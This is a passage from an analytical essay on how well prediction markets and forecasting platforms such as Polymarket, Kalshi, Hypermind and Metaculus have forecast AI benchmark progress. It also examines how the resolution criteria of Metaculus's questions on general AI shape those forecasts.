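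Traders may also overreact to dramatic news about subjects they don't know well. *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (Ahart, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic in 2026. After an outbreak on a cruise ship in early May, the price implied a 19% chance. About a month later it was 5%, with about $14 million in shares traded, while an infectious-disease researcher called the chance of a global outbreak "very, very low". The fall doesn't prove that 19% was wrong, because traders had learned more about the outbreak by then. The contract was heavily traded, but Richard Borghesi, who studies prediction markets at the University of South Florida, told Ahart that prices are less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge.

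### Good calibration with little knowledge

A forecaster can be as well calibrated as the forecasts in the study and still beat them by better distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. Tabarrok's (2026) praise for the study's main finding, "Can't beat that," in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* is therefore too strong.

Kalshi's markets are a real example of how little skill calibration can require. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) examines 347,373 of them, using the price halfway through each market's life. In 305,064 markets, or 88%, the price was between 45% and 50%. These markets had an average price of 47.5%, and 45.8% of them resolved Yes. Most were short-term, recurring contracts whose outcomes were close to a coin flip.

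That is good calibration, with an error of less than two percentage points. But giving all of these contracts a 47.5% chance would produce a Brier score of 0.249, barely better than the 0.25 from giving them all 50%. The prices may have been as good as anyone could make them, yet they contain almost no information about which contracts would resolve Yes, and they don't show whether Kalshi's traders can forecast AI.

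Contracts like these can dominate an average over a very large number of markets. If the million forecasts in the Tel Aviv study include a similar share of near coin flips, the overall result describes those contracts much better than it describes the few about AI several years ahead. The remaining 42,309 Kalshi markets were even better calibrated, with an average error of 0.7 percentage points.

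### Why platforms are hard to rank

Brier scores take discrimination into account, but they also depend on how hard the questions are. Suppose Dan forecasts 100 easy questions, such as whether various small companies will release the world's best AI model this month, and only five of the events happen. Dan gives every event the same 15% chance, which is three times too high and doesn't distinguish between the companies. His Brier score is 0.058.

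Eva forecasts 100 hard questions, and 50 of the events happen. She gives 80% to half of the questions and 20% to the rest, and the events in each group happen at the rate she forecast. Her score is 0.16, nearly three times as high as Dan's, although she is the better forecaster. The table shows how they would score if both answered both sets, with Eva giving 5% to every easy question and Dan giving 50% to every hard one.

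| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | 0.058 | 0.25 |
| Eva | 0.048 | 0.16 |

Eva scores better than Dan on both the easy and the hard questions. But a ranking that compared Dan's score on the easy questions with Eva's on the hard ones would put Dan first.

A skill score can partly correct for this. It measures a forecaster's improvement over a simple baseline, as a percentage of the baseline's score. If the baseline is answering 50% every time, Dan's skill on the easy questions is 77% and Eva's on the hard ones is 36%, which is still the wrong order. If the baseline is the share of events that happened in each set, Dan's skill is −21% and Eva's is still 36%. Even this better baseline doesn't account for whether the remaining uncertainty could be reduced, so a good forecaster would still show little skill on coin flips.

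Published rankings of the real platforms disagree. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University found Polymarket the least accurate and Kalshi the next least accurate. In the figures that Servan-Schreiber uses, Kalshi does worse than Polymarket, at 0.199 against 0.165. But when he recalculates the scores as if both exchanges had Hypermind's mix of topics, Kalshi does slightly better, at 0.151 against 0.155.

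Sports explain part of the change. Kalshi scored 0.336 on sports, worse than a coin flip, and Hypermind has few sports markets. The recalculation also triples the weight of Kalshi's economics markets, where it scored 0.073. Only about 13 of the 183 Kalshi markets (7%) were about economics. If Kalshi had matched Polymarket's score on economics, it would have stayed behind.

### Comparisons on similar questions

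The remedy is to compare forecasts of the same events on the same days. Karvetski did this for interest-rate decisions in *Testing Polymarket's “Most Accurate” Claim*. He is a data scientist at Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. He was responding to Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, who had called the exchange "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now".

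The test covers all 25 recent meetings of the central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain and Japan for which both Polymarket and Good Judgment had forecasts. For each day, Karvetski compared the probabilities they gave to the bank raising, holding or cutting its interest rate. Because the scores combine three outcomes, they aren't directly comparable with the scores above.

| | Superforecasters | Polymarket |
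|---|---|---|
| Average over 1,756 daily forecasts | 0.135 | 0.159 |
| Average over 25 meetings | 0.102 | 0.126 |

The superforecasters did better on 76% of the days. Polymarket's score was about 18% worse when averaged over daily forecasts, which gives more weight to meetings that people could forecast for longer, and 24% worse when averaged over meetings, which counts each one equally.

This is better evidence than any ranking based on different questions, but the 1,756 forecasts are not independent. Each meeting contributed about 70 daily forecasts on average, and forecasts on consecutive days are usually close. The number of independent tests is therefore nearer to 25, and Karvetski doesn't estimate how often a gap of this size would arise by chance. The superforecasters could also look up Polymarket's public prices so, as with the Good Judgment Project's traders, their success doesn't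 show how well they would do without a market to consult.

Interest-rate decisions also differ from AI milestones in that central banks meet on fixed dates, choose from a few familiar options and announce their decision, so there is little dispute about how a question resolves. Skilled forecasters can also learn from decades of earlier decisions. The result supports using superforecasters for questions of that kind, but assuming they would have the same advantage on a new AI benchmark would be a guess.

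Hypermind's report covers more subjects but doesn't match individual questions. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who wrote it, also has an interest in the result. Hypermind competes with the exchanges, and he writes in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026) that he has earned his living from prediction markets for 25 years. Hypermind gives every trader the same amount of play money and never refills it, so those who trade badly lose influence. The best traders share a few thousand euros in prizes each year.

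The report analyses 1,141 Hypermind markets that resolved between May 2014 and July 2026. For the other two platforms, Servan-Schreiber took scores from Brier.fyi, an independent project that had identified 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets with close counterparts elsewhere. Hypermind scored 0.119, better than Polymarket or Kalshi even after he adjusted for topics. He concludes only that the three platforms are about equally accurate, because a decisive test would need identically worded questions and forecasts from the same dates.

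That caution is right for other reasons too. The scores use the price halfway through each market's life, which might be a week before resolution in one market and a year before in another. Hypermind's score also treats each outcome of a multiple-choice market as a separate yes-or-no question, which can make forecasts look better than they are. In a contest with ten candidates, someone who knows nothing and gives each a 10% chance scores 0.09. The comparison is fair only if the other samples contain a similar share of such contracts.

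The three platforms were also similarly calibrated, with average errors of 1.8 percentage points for Hypermind, 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi. Servan-Schreiber points out that Hypermind's error is small enough to be due to chance, while the errors of the two exchanges are not. But Hypermind's sample is much smaller, and statistical tests can detect only larger errors in a smaller sample.

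The report weakens the claim that markets need real money to produce useful forecasts, but it provides little evidence about AI. Only 4% of Hypermind's markets, about 46, were about science, technology or health. On the same group of subjects, Polymarket scored 0.103 over about 28 markets and Kalshi scored 0.192 over about 37. This gap is not a good reason to trust Polymarket's AI contracts over Kalshi's, because it could easily be due to the small number of markets and the different questions on each platform.

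## Early contests on AI benchmarks at Hypermind and Metaculus

From 2019 to 2022, Hypermind and Metaculus ran several forecasting contests about AI progress. The AI systems are now out of date, but enough questions have resolved to show how well crowds forecast benchmark scores a year or more ahead.

### Four benchmarks at Hypermind

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest at Hypermind with money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Forecasters predicted the highest score that any AI would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They had until the end of September to enter. Hypermind usually runs a market, but this contest was a prediction poll because people entered probability distributions, which showed how likely they thought each possible score was. Each benchmark had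 $5,000 in prizes, with more of the money for forecasts of the later years.

The MATH benchmark consists of hard high-school competition problems to which an AI must write out the answer. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and the adversarial version of CIFAR-10 measures how well a system recognises images that someone has altered to fool it. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the crowd's central forecasts for June 2022 with the results:

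| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the crowd's 90% confidence intervals. If forecasters are well calibrated and the four questions are independent, two or more such misses should happen only about 5% of the time. These questions weren't independent, because a better language model tends to raise the scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the two misses are weaker evidence of overconfidence than that figure suggests. The size of the miss on MATH is stronger evidence, because the crowd had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely.

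Google published the 50.3% result, from a language model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of far too low.

A delay would have made only that year's forecast accurate, though. The crowd expected scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. By mid-2022, Minerva had already passed its forecast for 2024 and almost reached its forecast for 2025. By 2025, AI systems were scoring above 97% on a sample of the benchmark's problems.

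### Explaining the miss on MATH

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. With 60 to 70 people forecasting each benchmark, the average prize was only about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each year's forecast. Hypermind's software also limited how widely people could spread their probabilities, which may have made them look more certain than they were.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good general record, took part and commented on the software's limit under Steinhardt's post. He had not reached the limit on MATH, though he said he would probably have given high scores more weight if the software had allowed more flexible curves. Even then, he was 90% sure the result would have been above his 95th percentile, the score he gave AI only a 5% chance of exceeding. He thought there was a 40% chance that a looser limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range.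 The software could therefore plausibly explain the miss on MMLU but is unlikely to explain the one on MATH. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022*, Lifland reports that he finished 70th of 146 in the contest, slightly above average, despite missing badly on two questions.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong track record and an interest in AI, for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026. These forecasters were better paid and more carefully selected, and they had better software that let them enter any distribution, but they also underestimated progress. They gave AI only about a 25% chance of exceeding 50.3% by 2026, and Minerva reached that score in 2022.

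A reader who commented on the post gave a better explanation. When the contest opened, researchers had published only a couple of attempts at MATH, so the low record was weak evidence of how hard the problems would be for a system designed to solve them. Scores on new benchmarks had also jumped before. The record on LAMBADA, a language benchmark, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. A forecaster who had looked up several such cases might still have expected a low score on MATH, but would have assigned more probability to a high one. The reader admitted to arguing with hindsight, and one striking precedent doesn't show how common such jumps are.

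Steinhardt suspected that machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the crowd, but he had no forecasts from them to check. In 2021 he had been surprised that the crowd expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he considered himself more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. A year later, his opinion of experts improved after he saw numerical forecasts that AI experts had made for another tournament. His earlier opinion was based on informal hallway conversations, where people tend not to choose numbers carefully.

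### The same questions on two sites

For the second round, Metaculus asked about MATH and MMLU with the same resolution criteria as Hypermind. This allows a direct comparison of the two sites. Steinhardt made his own forecasts too, after an hour's discussion with his research group, and published them in July 2022 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. The table shows the median forecasts at that time for June 2023:

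| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus | 74% | near 82% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Actual score | 69.6% | 86.4% |

For his MATH forecast, Steinhardt noted that the record had been rising by about 2.9 percentage points a month, which would take it from 50% to 85% in a year. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early gain, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which gives 71%. He also listed improvements that researchers could easily make, such as training on more mathematics or choosing better among a model's many attempted answers, and again arrived at 71%. He allowed a 12% chance of little or no progress, since it was possible that nobody would publish a better system. Finally, he raised his median to 73% because Metaculus was at 74%, so their agreement is not independent support for either forecast.

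Steinhardt's reasoning about MMLU suggests that Hypermind's forecasters overlooked how much combining existing models could raise the score. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva did much better on the science and mathematics questions. Using each model on the subjects it was better at would have given 74.2%, already above Hypermind's median for a year later. Steinhardt thought there was about a 65% chance that someone would combine the two models' strengths within that year. OpenAI's GPT-4 ended up setting the new record.

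In 2023, Steinhardt ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself and put Hypermind last, although Hypermind's forecasters had about a month longer to answer. That ranking depends heavily on MMLU, where the result was again far outside Hypermind's range. On MATH, he thought Hypermind had done better than Metaculus, because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result. One question, decided by one new model, is a weak basis for preferring one site to the other. Both contests were polls, so comparing them doesn't help in choosing between polls and markets. The comparison does show that two crowds' forecasts on the same question, made at about the same time, can differ by ten points.

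Steinhardt also reviewed his reasoning. He had correctly expected gains from larger and better-trained models, but had forgotten that developers would also train them on more data, and that a new system could be worse than the old one in some respects. For example, the system that set the MATH record, a version of GPT-4, had additional training on 1.5 billion tokens (units of text) of mathematics, compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

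The improvement he had ranked first, a better way of choosing among many attempted answers, appeared in the same research. It added about ten points but didn't count, because the researchers had trained it on data that the rules excluded. Under looser rules the result would have been about 80%, and the Metaculus median of 74% would have been too low instead of too high.

The rules gave Steinhardt the final say on ambiguous MATH results even though he was forecasting them himself, which he called "a bit sketchy". A harder case came up in August 2023, when researchers reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code had scored 84.3% on MATH. Some people in the discussion that followed said this shouldn't count, because the people who had taken the test for comparison couldn't use calculators. Others found nothing in the Metaculus question that ruled it out.

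### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy had already commissioned a much larger set of forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. The 111 questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of research papers in various fields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Their lead times ranged from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed these for Open Philanthropy, using the site's forecast when each question closed to new answers.

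He found no overall bias towards faster or slower progress, but only because errors in different subjects cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They may also have slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

Prieto doubts one reading of this pattern, that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the wider world lag behind. Several of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations, and some of the top machines lack the graphics chips on which developers train AI. The number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Forecasters who overestimated these quantities therefore didn't necessarily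 overestimate AI.

The underestimates of benchmark scores are easier to interpret, and they agree with the Hypermind results. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants in its tournament had also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a different survey were mostly close to the outcomes.

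By contrast, an earlier analysis by the forecaster Charles Dillon, from July 2021, suggests that Metaculus forecasters expected too many AI developments on yes-or-no questions. Dillon looked at 41 questions on whether a development would happen by a given date. The median forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, a number that low would occur about 2.5% of the time. AI developments often depend on one another, however, which makes the result less surprising. Together with Prieto's finding, the result is consistent with crowds expecting too many events and too little improvement on benchmarks, similar to the technology bias in the million-forecast study.

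When the tournament's forecasters were too optimistic, they often missed by a wide margin. If a crowd is well calibrated, the true value should fall between its 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below its 10th. Among the overestimates, Prieto found more results below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Dillon had found similar overconfidence in both directions. On 16 numerical questions, only two answers fell in the middle half of the crowd's distribution, where about eight should have.

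#### A low score that is hard to read

The tournament's average log score was 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better on this scale, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over a question's allowed range scores zero. If the site used natural logarithms, 0.701 corresponds to giving the true answer about twice the probability that an even spread would, and 2.17 to almost nine times.

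Part of this large gap could come from the range of answers each question allowed. Suppose a forecaster spreads all their probability evenly between 60% and 70% for a benchmark score, and the true score falls in that range. If the question allows answers from 0% to 100%, this forecast gives the true value ten times the probability that an even spread over the full range would, and scores 2.30. If the question allows only 55% to 75%, the same forecast scores 0.69. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less effort despite the prizes. Nobody can tell how much these reasons matter without adjusting for the width of each range.

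Timing also complicates the comparison. Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, pointed out that many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site. On an ordinary question, forecasters can base their final forecast on news from the last few days before resolution.

About 70% of the tournament forecasts did better than an even spread, which may also be a better result than it sounds. Mühlbacher gave the example of someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice. That person will beat an even spread over the eleven possible sums only two times in three, because the rest of the time the dice land on an unlikely sum, such as 3 or 11, which the exact odds give less probability than an even spread would.

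Prieto found no relationship between accuracy and the number of forecasters. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and he thinks that adding people helps little beyond about 30. His finding therefore doesn't show that a crowd of five would do as well.

He also found no effect of lead time, but 69 questions were too few to rule out a large one. The 95% range for the change in log score per unit of extra lead time was −0.002 to 0.002. If the unit is a day, as the size of these figures suggests, an extra year could have lowered or raised the score by about 0.7, as much as the average score itself. The analysis couldn't include the questions with the longest lead times because they had not resolved yet.

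Forecasts on a smaller set of Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020 scored better. A mix of the site's top forecasters and AI safety experts answered these questions on a separate part of the site, and their average log score on numerical questions was 1.766. Selecting the forecasters may have helped, as it did in the Good Judgment Project. But only 11 numerical questions had resolved, and they were not the same questions as in the larger set.

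Open Philanthropy's questions also ran on Hypermind, but Prieto left the forecasts made there out of his analysis. Steinhardt's questions about MATH and MMLU therefore still provide the best comparison of Hypermind and Metaculus.

#### Were these the right questions?

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), Nuño Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, argues that forecasts are most valuable when someone commissions them for a particular decision. He argues that the tournament's questions had little connection to any decision, a problem that better accuracy wouldn't fix. They covered, for example, how many papers on language processing researchers would post by 2030 and what share of American economic output would come from software and information services. Sempere would rather ask whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, though he concedes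 that such questions may be harder to resolve.

Even the technical questions could be ambiguous, such as those about computing power per dollar. Sempere notes that engineers can count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation or two, and that a chip's speed also depends on how many digits of precision it uses. The chips' real price is also hard to determine if a chip maker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the maker's chips.

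### Was Metaculus "near chance"?

In March 2023, Vasco Grilo started a dispute over whether Metaculus's AI forecasts were any good. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) examined the site's Community Prediction, the median of its users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. According to Metaculus's track-record page, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 on all yes-or-no questions but 0.237 on those in the AI category. Grilo's own calculation for the category gave 0.230 on 33 questions. These scores are averages over the whole time a question was open. Forecasting 50% on every question would score 0.25, and Grilo described the AI forecasts as close to random.

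Grilo was less dismissive of another of the site's forecasts, the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and then extremises the result. It scored 0.168 in the AI category.

Metaculus replied in May 2023 in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*. Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who both worked there, argued that the 0.237 figure came from a small subset of the site's AI questions. They included all 152 resolved questions from four overlapping AI categories. Of these, 64 were yes-or-no questions and 88 had a number or a date as the answer.

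| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to numerical questions, and lower is again better. If people forecast a benchmark score between 0% and 100%, their distribution implies a probability that the score will be at most 10%, at most 11%, and so on for every threshold. Each of these is a yes-or-no forecast with its own Brier score, and the CRPS is the average of these Brier scores.

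#### What counts as chance

For the yes-or-no questions, Metaculus defined chance as always answering 50%. Someone who picks probabilities at random would score 0.33 on average. The Community Prediction improved on the 50% baseline's score by 17%, and the Metaculus Prediction improved on it by 27%.

A tougher baseline gives every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions that resolved Yes. In Grilo's sample that share was about 36.5%, and the baseline would have scored 0.232. The Community Prediction did no better, but the comparison is unfair because nobody knew the share in advance.

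Grilo built a fairer baseline the following month in *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*. He forecast each question using only the outcomes of earlier questions in the same category. If s of n earlier questions had resolved Yes, the forecast was (s + 1)/(n + 2), so after three Yes answers in eight questions it would be 4/10, or 40%. On AI questions this formula scored 0.248, while the Community Prediction scored 0.210 in Grilo's larger sample. The latter score is almost the same as Metaculus's own figure, so the two sides' numbers agreed closely once they used similar samples.

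For numerical questions, a chance forecast spreads probability evenly over the allowed range. Its CRPS ranges from 0.083, if the answer is exactly in the middle, to 0.333, if it is at either end. If answers are equally likely to fall anywhere, the average is 0.167, close to the 0.172 in the table. The Community Prediction's 0.096 should therefore be compared with 0.172, not 0.25, which makes it a 44% improvement over chance.

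Metaculus concluded that its forecasters did better on numerical questions than on yes-or-no ones. But it judged the numerical forecasts against an even spread of probability across the possible values, which is very easy to beat. Someone who knows that the record on a benchmark is 60% can rule out every lower value, because a record can't fall, and so can beat the even spread without forecasting any progress. A trend line through recent scores would have been a more useful baseline, but Metaculus didn't test one.

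#### What each side established

Metaculus ran a simulation and found that if all 64 yes-or-no forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, they would still have scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time through bad luck. Metaculus reasoned that because the data were consistent with perfect calibration, nobody could conclude that the forecasts were near chance.

Good calibration alone doesn't show that forecasts are informative, because answering 50% every time can also be perfectly calibrated. Better evidence for Metaculus is that its forecasts beat both the 50% answer and the record of earlier questions. When Metaculus repeatedly resampled the numerical questions, the average score was as bad as the score from spreading probability evenly less than 0.1% of the time, so that result is also very unlikely to be luck.

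Grilo's description is nonetheless fair for Community Predictions read long before a question resolves. On the AI questions in Metaculus's track record at the time, the Community Prediction scored 0.240 six months before resolution and 0.254 a year before, in practice no better than answering 50%. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.119 and 0.107 at the same points. Only 21 questions had been open for six months and 13 for a year, too few to measure the difference precisely. Still, anyone who wanted an early forecast had good reason to prefer the Metaculus Prediction, which used forecasters' track records.

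On numerical questions, the simpler forecast did slightly better. Metaculus staff explained in the discussion under Metaculus's reply that the Community Prediction was already overconfident on the worst of these questions, and extremising made it more so. The difference is larger on the log score, which penalises confident errors more heavily.

Neither side separated forecasts of AI capabilities from the rest. The 152 questions also covered research funding, new laws, export bans and the popularity of academic fields, and Metaculus cautioned that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question. Separate results for each subject in Prieto's tournament showed that the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated paper counts, errors that an average over all the questions would largely hide.

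## The Metaculus questions on when general AI will arrive

Two Metaculus questions attract far more attention than most of the AI questions behind those averages. One is when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system, and the other is when somebody will do the same for the first general AI system. By July 2026 each had at least 1,800 forecasters, compared with 25 to 100 for each question in Prieto's tournament.

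Forecasters answer with a probability distribution over dates. In July 2026, the median date on Metaculus for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. For general AI, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Both medians may have moved since, because AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

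The Metaculus forecasts are for when one AI system will pass a particular set of tests. A reader who sees the dates only in a headline could mistake them for forecasts of when AI will match people at most mental work.

### What each question requires

Each question lists four tests, and a single system has to pass all of them.

| Question | Test | State of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | The contest has ended, but a similar test would count |
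| Weakly general | 90% on Winograd schemas, in a version where people also score at least 90% | Score reached |
| Weakly general | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score reached, but outsiders can't check the training data |
| Weakly general | All 24 rooms of the game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Still holding the question open in 2025 |
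| General | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | AI has passed a five-minute test |
| General | Assembling a complex model car from written instructions, using a robot | Robotics lags behind |
| General | An average of 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject | Average reached |
| General | 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Developers mostly report newer benchmarks |

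In a Turing test, judges hold a conversation and try to tell a machine from a person. A Winograd schema is a sentence that takes some knowledge of the world to understand. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the reader must work out that "it" means the trophy. The SAT is an American university entrance exam. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game from the 1980s that is hard for AI to learn, because a player must do many things right before scoring any points.

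The rules for weakly general AI require a "unified" system, one that could, for instance, explain its answer to an exam question or describe its progress in the game. A developer therefore can't meet them by bundling a game-playing program with a chatbot.

Even the tests that now look easy can cause problems. Developers train their models on much of the public web and rarely publish the data, so outsiders can't count the SAT exams in it. A system could fail on MMLU because the answer key for just one of the 57 subjects had errors like those in FrontierMath.

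### A contest that no longer exists

The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing test competition. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post from May 2023, describes how the finals worked in 2018. Four judges each questioned four pairs, spending 25 minutes on each pair. Each pair consisted of one program and one person. A program won the silver medal if it fooled half the judges. The organisers held the contest once more in 2019, without judges, and then ended it.

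Five people answered Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021). Their median forecast was July 2031, and the question resolved as "Ambiguous". The weakly general question could still be resolved because its rules require a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so anyone can organise a substitute.

That wording doesn't specify how hard the substitute test must be. The 2018 contest chose its finalists with 20 fixed questions, which the post's author thought a suitably trained GPT-4 could answer like a person. The finals were much harder, because a judge who finds a weak point can keep asking about it. Metaculus administrators ruled that the test must be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges, after seeing that past judges had tested the chatbots with Winograd schemas.

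The old format also makes it nearly impossible to pass "reliably", because even a perfect imitation would fail about three contests in ten. If a program is so humanlike that each judge can only guess, it has a one-half probability of fooling each of the four judges, and its chance of fooling at least two is 11/16, or 69%.

To pass, a system must also avoid showing more knowledge than a person would. The creator of Mitsuku, the program that won the 2018 bronze medal, pointed out that giving the exact population of Norway would look less human than not knowing it. A developer who wants to win therefore has to train a model to seem ignorant, even though passing is supposed to be a milestone in intelligence.

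Question writers can guard against some of this. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an AI system checks draft questions before people forecast them. The checks include whether the source is 99% likely to exist when the question resolves and whether its method has changed recently. Hardly any contest or benchmark could meet the 99% standard for a question that may stay open for decades.

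### Tests that nobody runs

A test can also remain available but go unused. Montezuma's Revenge is still easy to obtain, but AI companies gain little by training their best general model on a 1980s game and counting its hours of play. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay about trying an OpenAI agent that controls a computer, describes the weakly general question as settled in spirit, with only this requirement keeping it open. But the agent struggled with spatial relationships in those trials, so the game may have been testing for a real limitation.

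In November 2025, the median answer to a related Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), was 29 April 2026. The question allows less than 30 minutes of play. In February 2026, the median for weakly general AI was still two years away. Only 62 people had answered the question about the game, so the difference could just reflect who they were. Forecasters could also expect weakly general AI later because it has to pass a Turing test, because one system has to pass all four tests, or because someone has to run them all.

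Turing tests take even more work to organise. A trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* cited an experiment in which people picked GPT-4.5, prompted to act human, as the real person 73% of the time. That is well above chance, but each conversation lasted five minutes, and the market's rules require at least two hours. A two-hour test would take judges and human participants much longer, and its organisers may gain little from a result that most people already expect.

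The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a long Turing test by 2029, which gives somebody a reason to run such a test. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus forecasters who would win, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance.

At the same time, the median on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029, with a 75% chance by October 2033. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates gives about a 54% chance by the end of 2029. The two questions have different rules and were answered by different people (525 on the bet and 175 on this one). But we would expect a gap of 30 points if forecasters thought AI would be able to pass and doubted that anyone would hold the test.

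### Forecasting the judge

Both questions require people to judge whether a demonstration counts. On the weakly general question, a confident and credible statement from a developer can be enough. If people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts of the author's choosing decide by majority vote. On the general question, Metaculus administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed and may accept a demonstration sufficiently similar to the model-car task.

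The chance that a question resolves Yes by a given date is therefore a product of three probabilities:

P(resolves Yes) = P(AI can do it) × P(someone shows it, if AI can) × P(the judge accepts it, if someone shows it)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will have the abilities by the end of 2028, a 60% chance that someone will then demonstrate them, and a 75% chance that the judge will agree. The forecaster should then give a 36% chance that the question resolves Yes. A reader who takes 36% as the chance that AI will have the abilities underestimates that chance by more than half. A lenient judge causes the opposite error, because a question can then resolve Yes before AI has the abilities that its author had in mind.

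Small differences in the rules greatly change an AI's chance of passing. The question about a long, informed Turing test counts an AI as passing if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five participants, the AI only has to seem more human than one of them. A judge who can only guess has a one in six chance of ranking the AI last. With four judges, an AI that is indistinguishable from a person would therefore pass 98% of the time, compared with 69% under the Loebner rules.

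Traders on Manifold faced the same problem. The rules of Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* called for agreement among industry experts. One trader bet on No because of the Montezuma's Revenge and "unified system" requirements. Another refused to bet, saying that industry experts are biased, and suggested a Turing test as a more scientific measure. A third replied that the term is poorly defined and that chatbots had already passed some versions. The traders were disagreeing about how to define and judge weak AGI rather than about how fast AI would improve. When real money is at stake, such disagreements can turn into disputes over who gets paid.

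### Fixed or amended criteria

Metaculus could fix some of these problems by rewriting the criteria. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes the general question's criteria as too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. They include robotics, so an AI could do most remote jobs and still fail because it lacked a robot that can build a model car. But they don't test for long projects or original scientific ideas, so an AI could also pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

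The results in mathematics show the mismatch, because solving open problems doesn't count towards either question, even though one of them requires a system to assemble the model car. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a bet on whether the system that eventually satisfies the general question will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI. Its price was 76%, but only seven people had traded, and they too were betting on one person's opinion.

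Fixed criteria are fairer to forecasters. Someone who read the rules for the weakly general AI question in 2020 might have given a late date because they expected the game to be the last test AI would pass. Dropping the game now because it seems irrelevant would penalise that person for reading the rules carefully. Fixed criteria also keep old and new forecasts comparable and make it harder for a judge with strong views about AI to influence the result.

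The general question uses the APPS benchmark, which dates from 2021, so people who forecast in 2020 can't have been answering exactly the present question. Some of the change in the median forecast since then could reflect changes to the question's rules rather than changes in AI.

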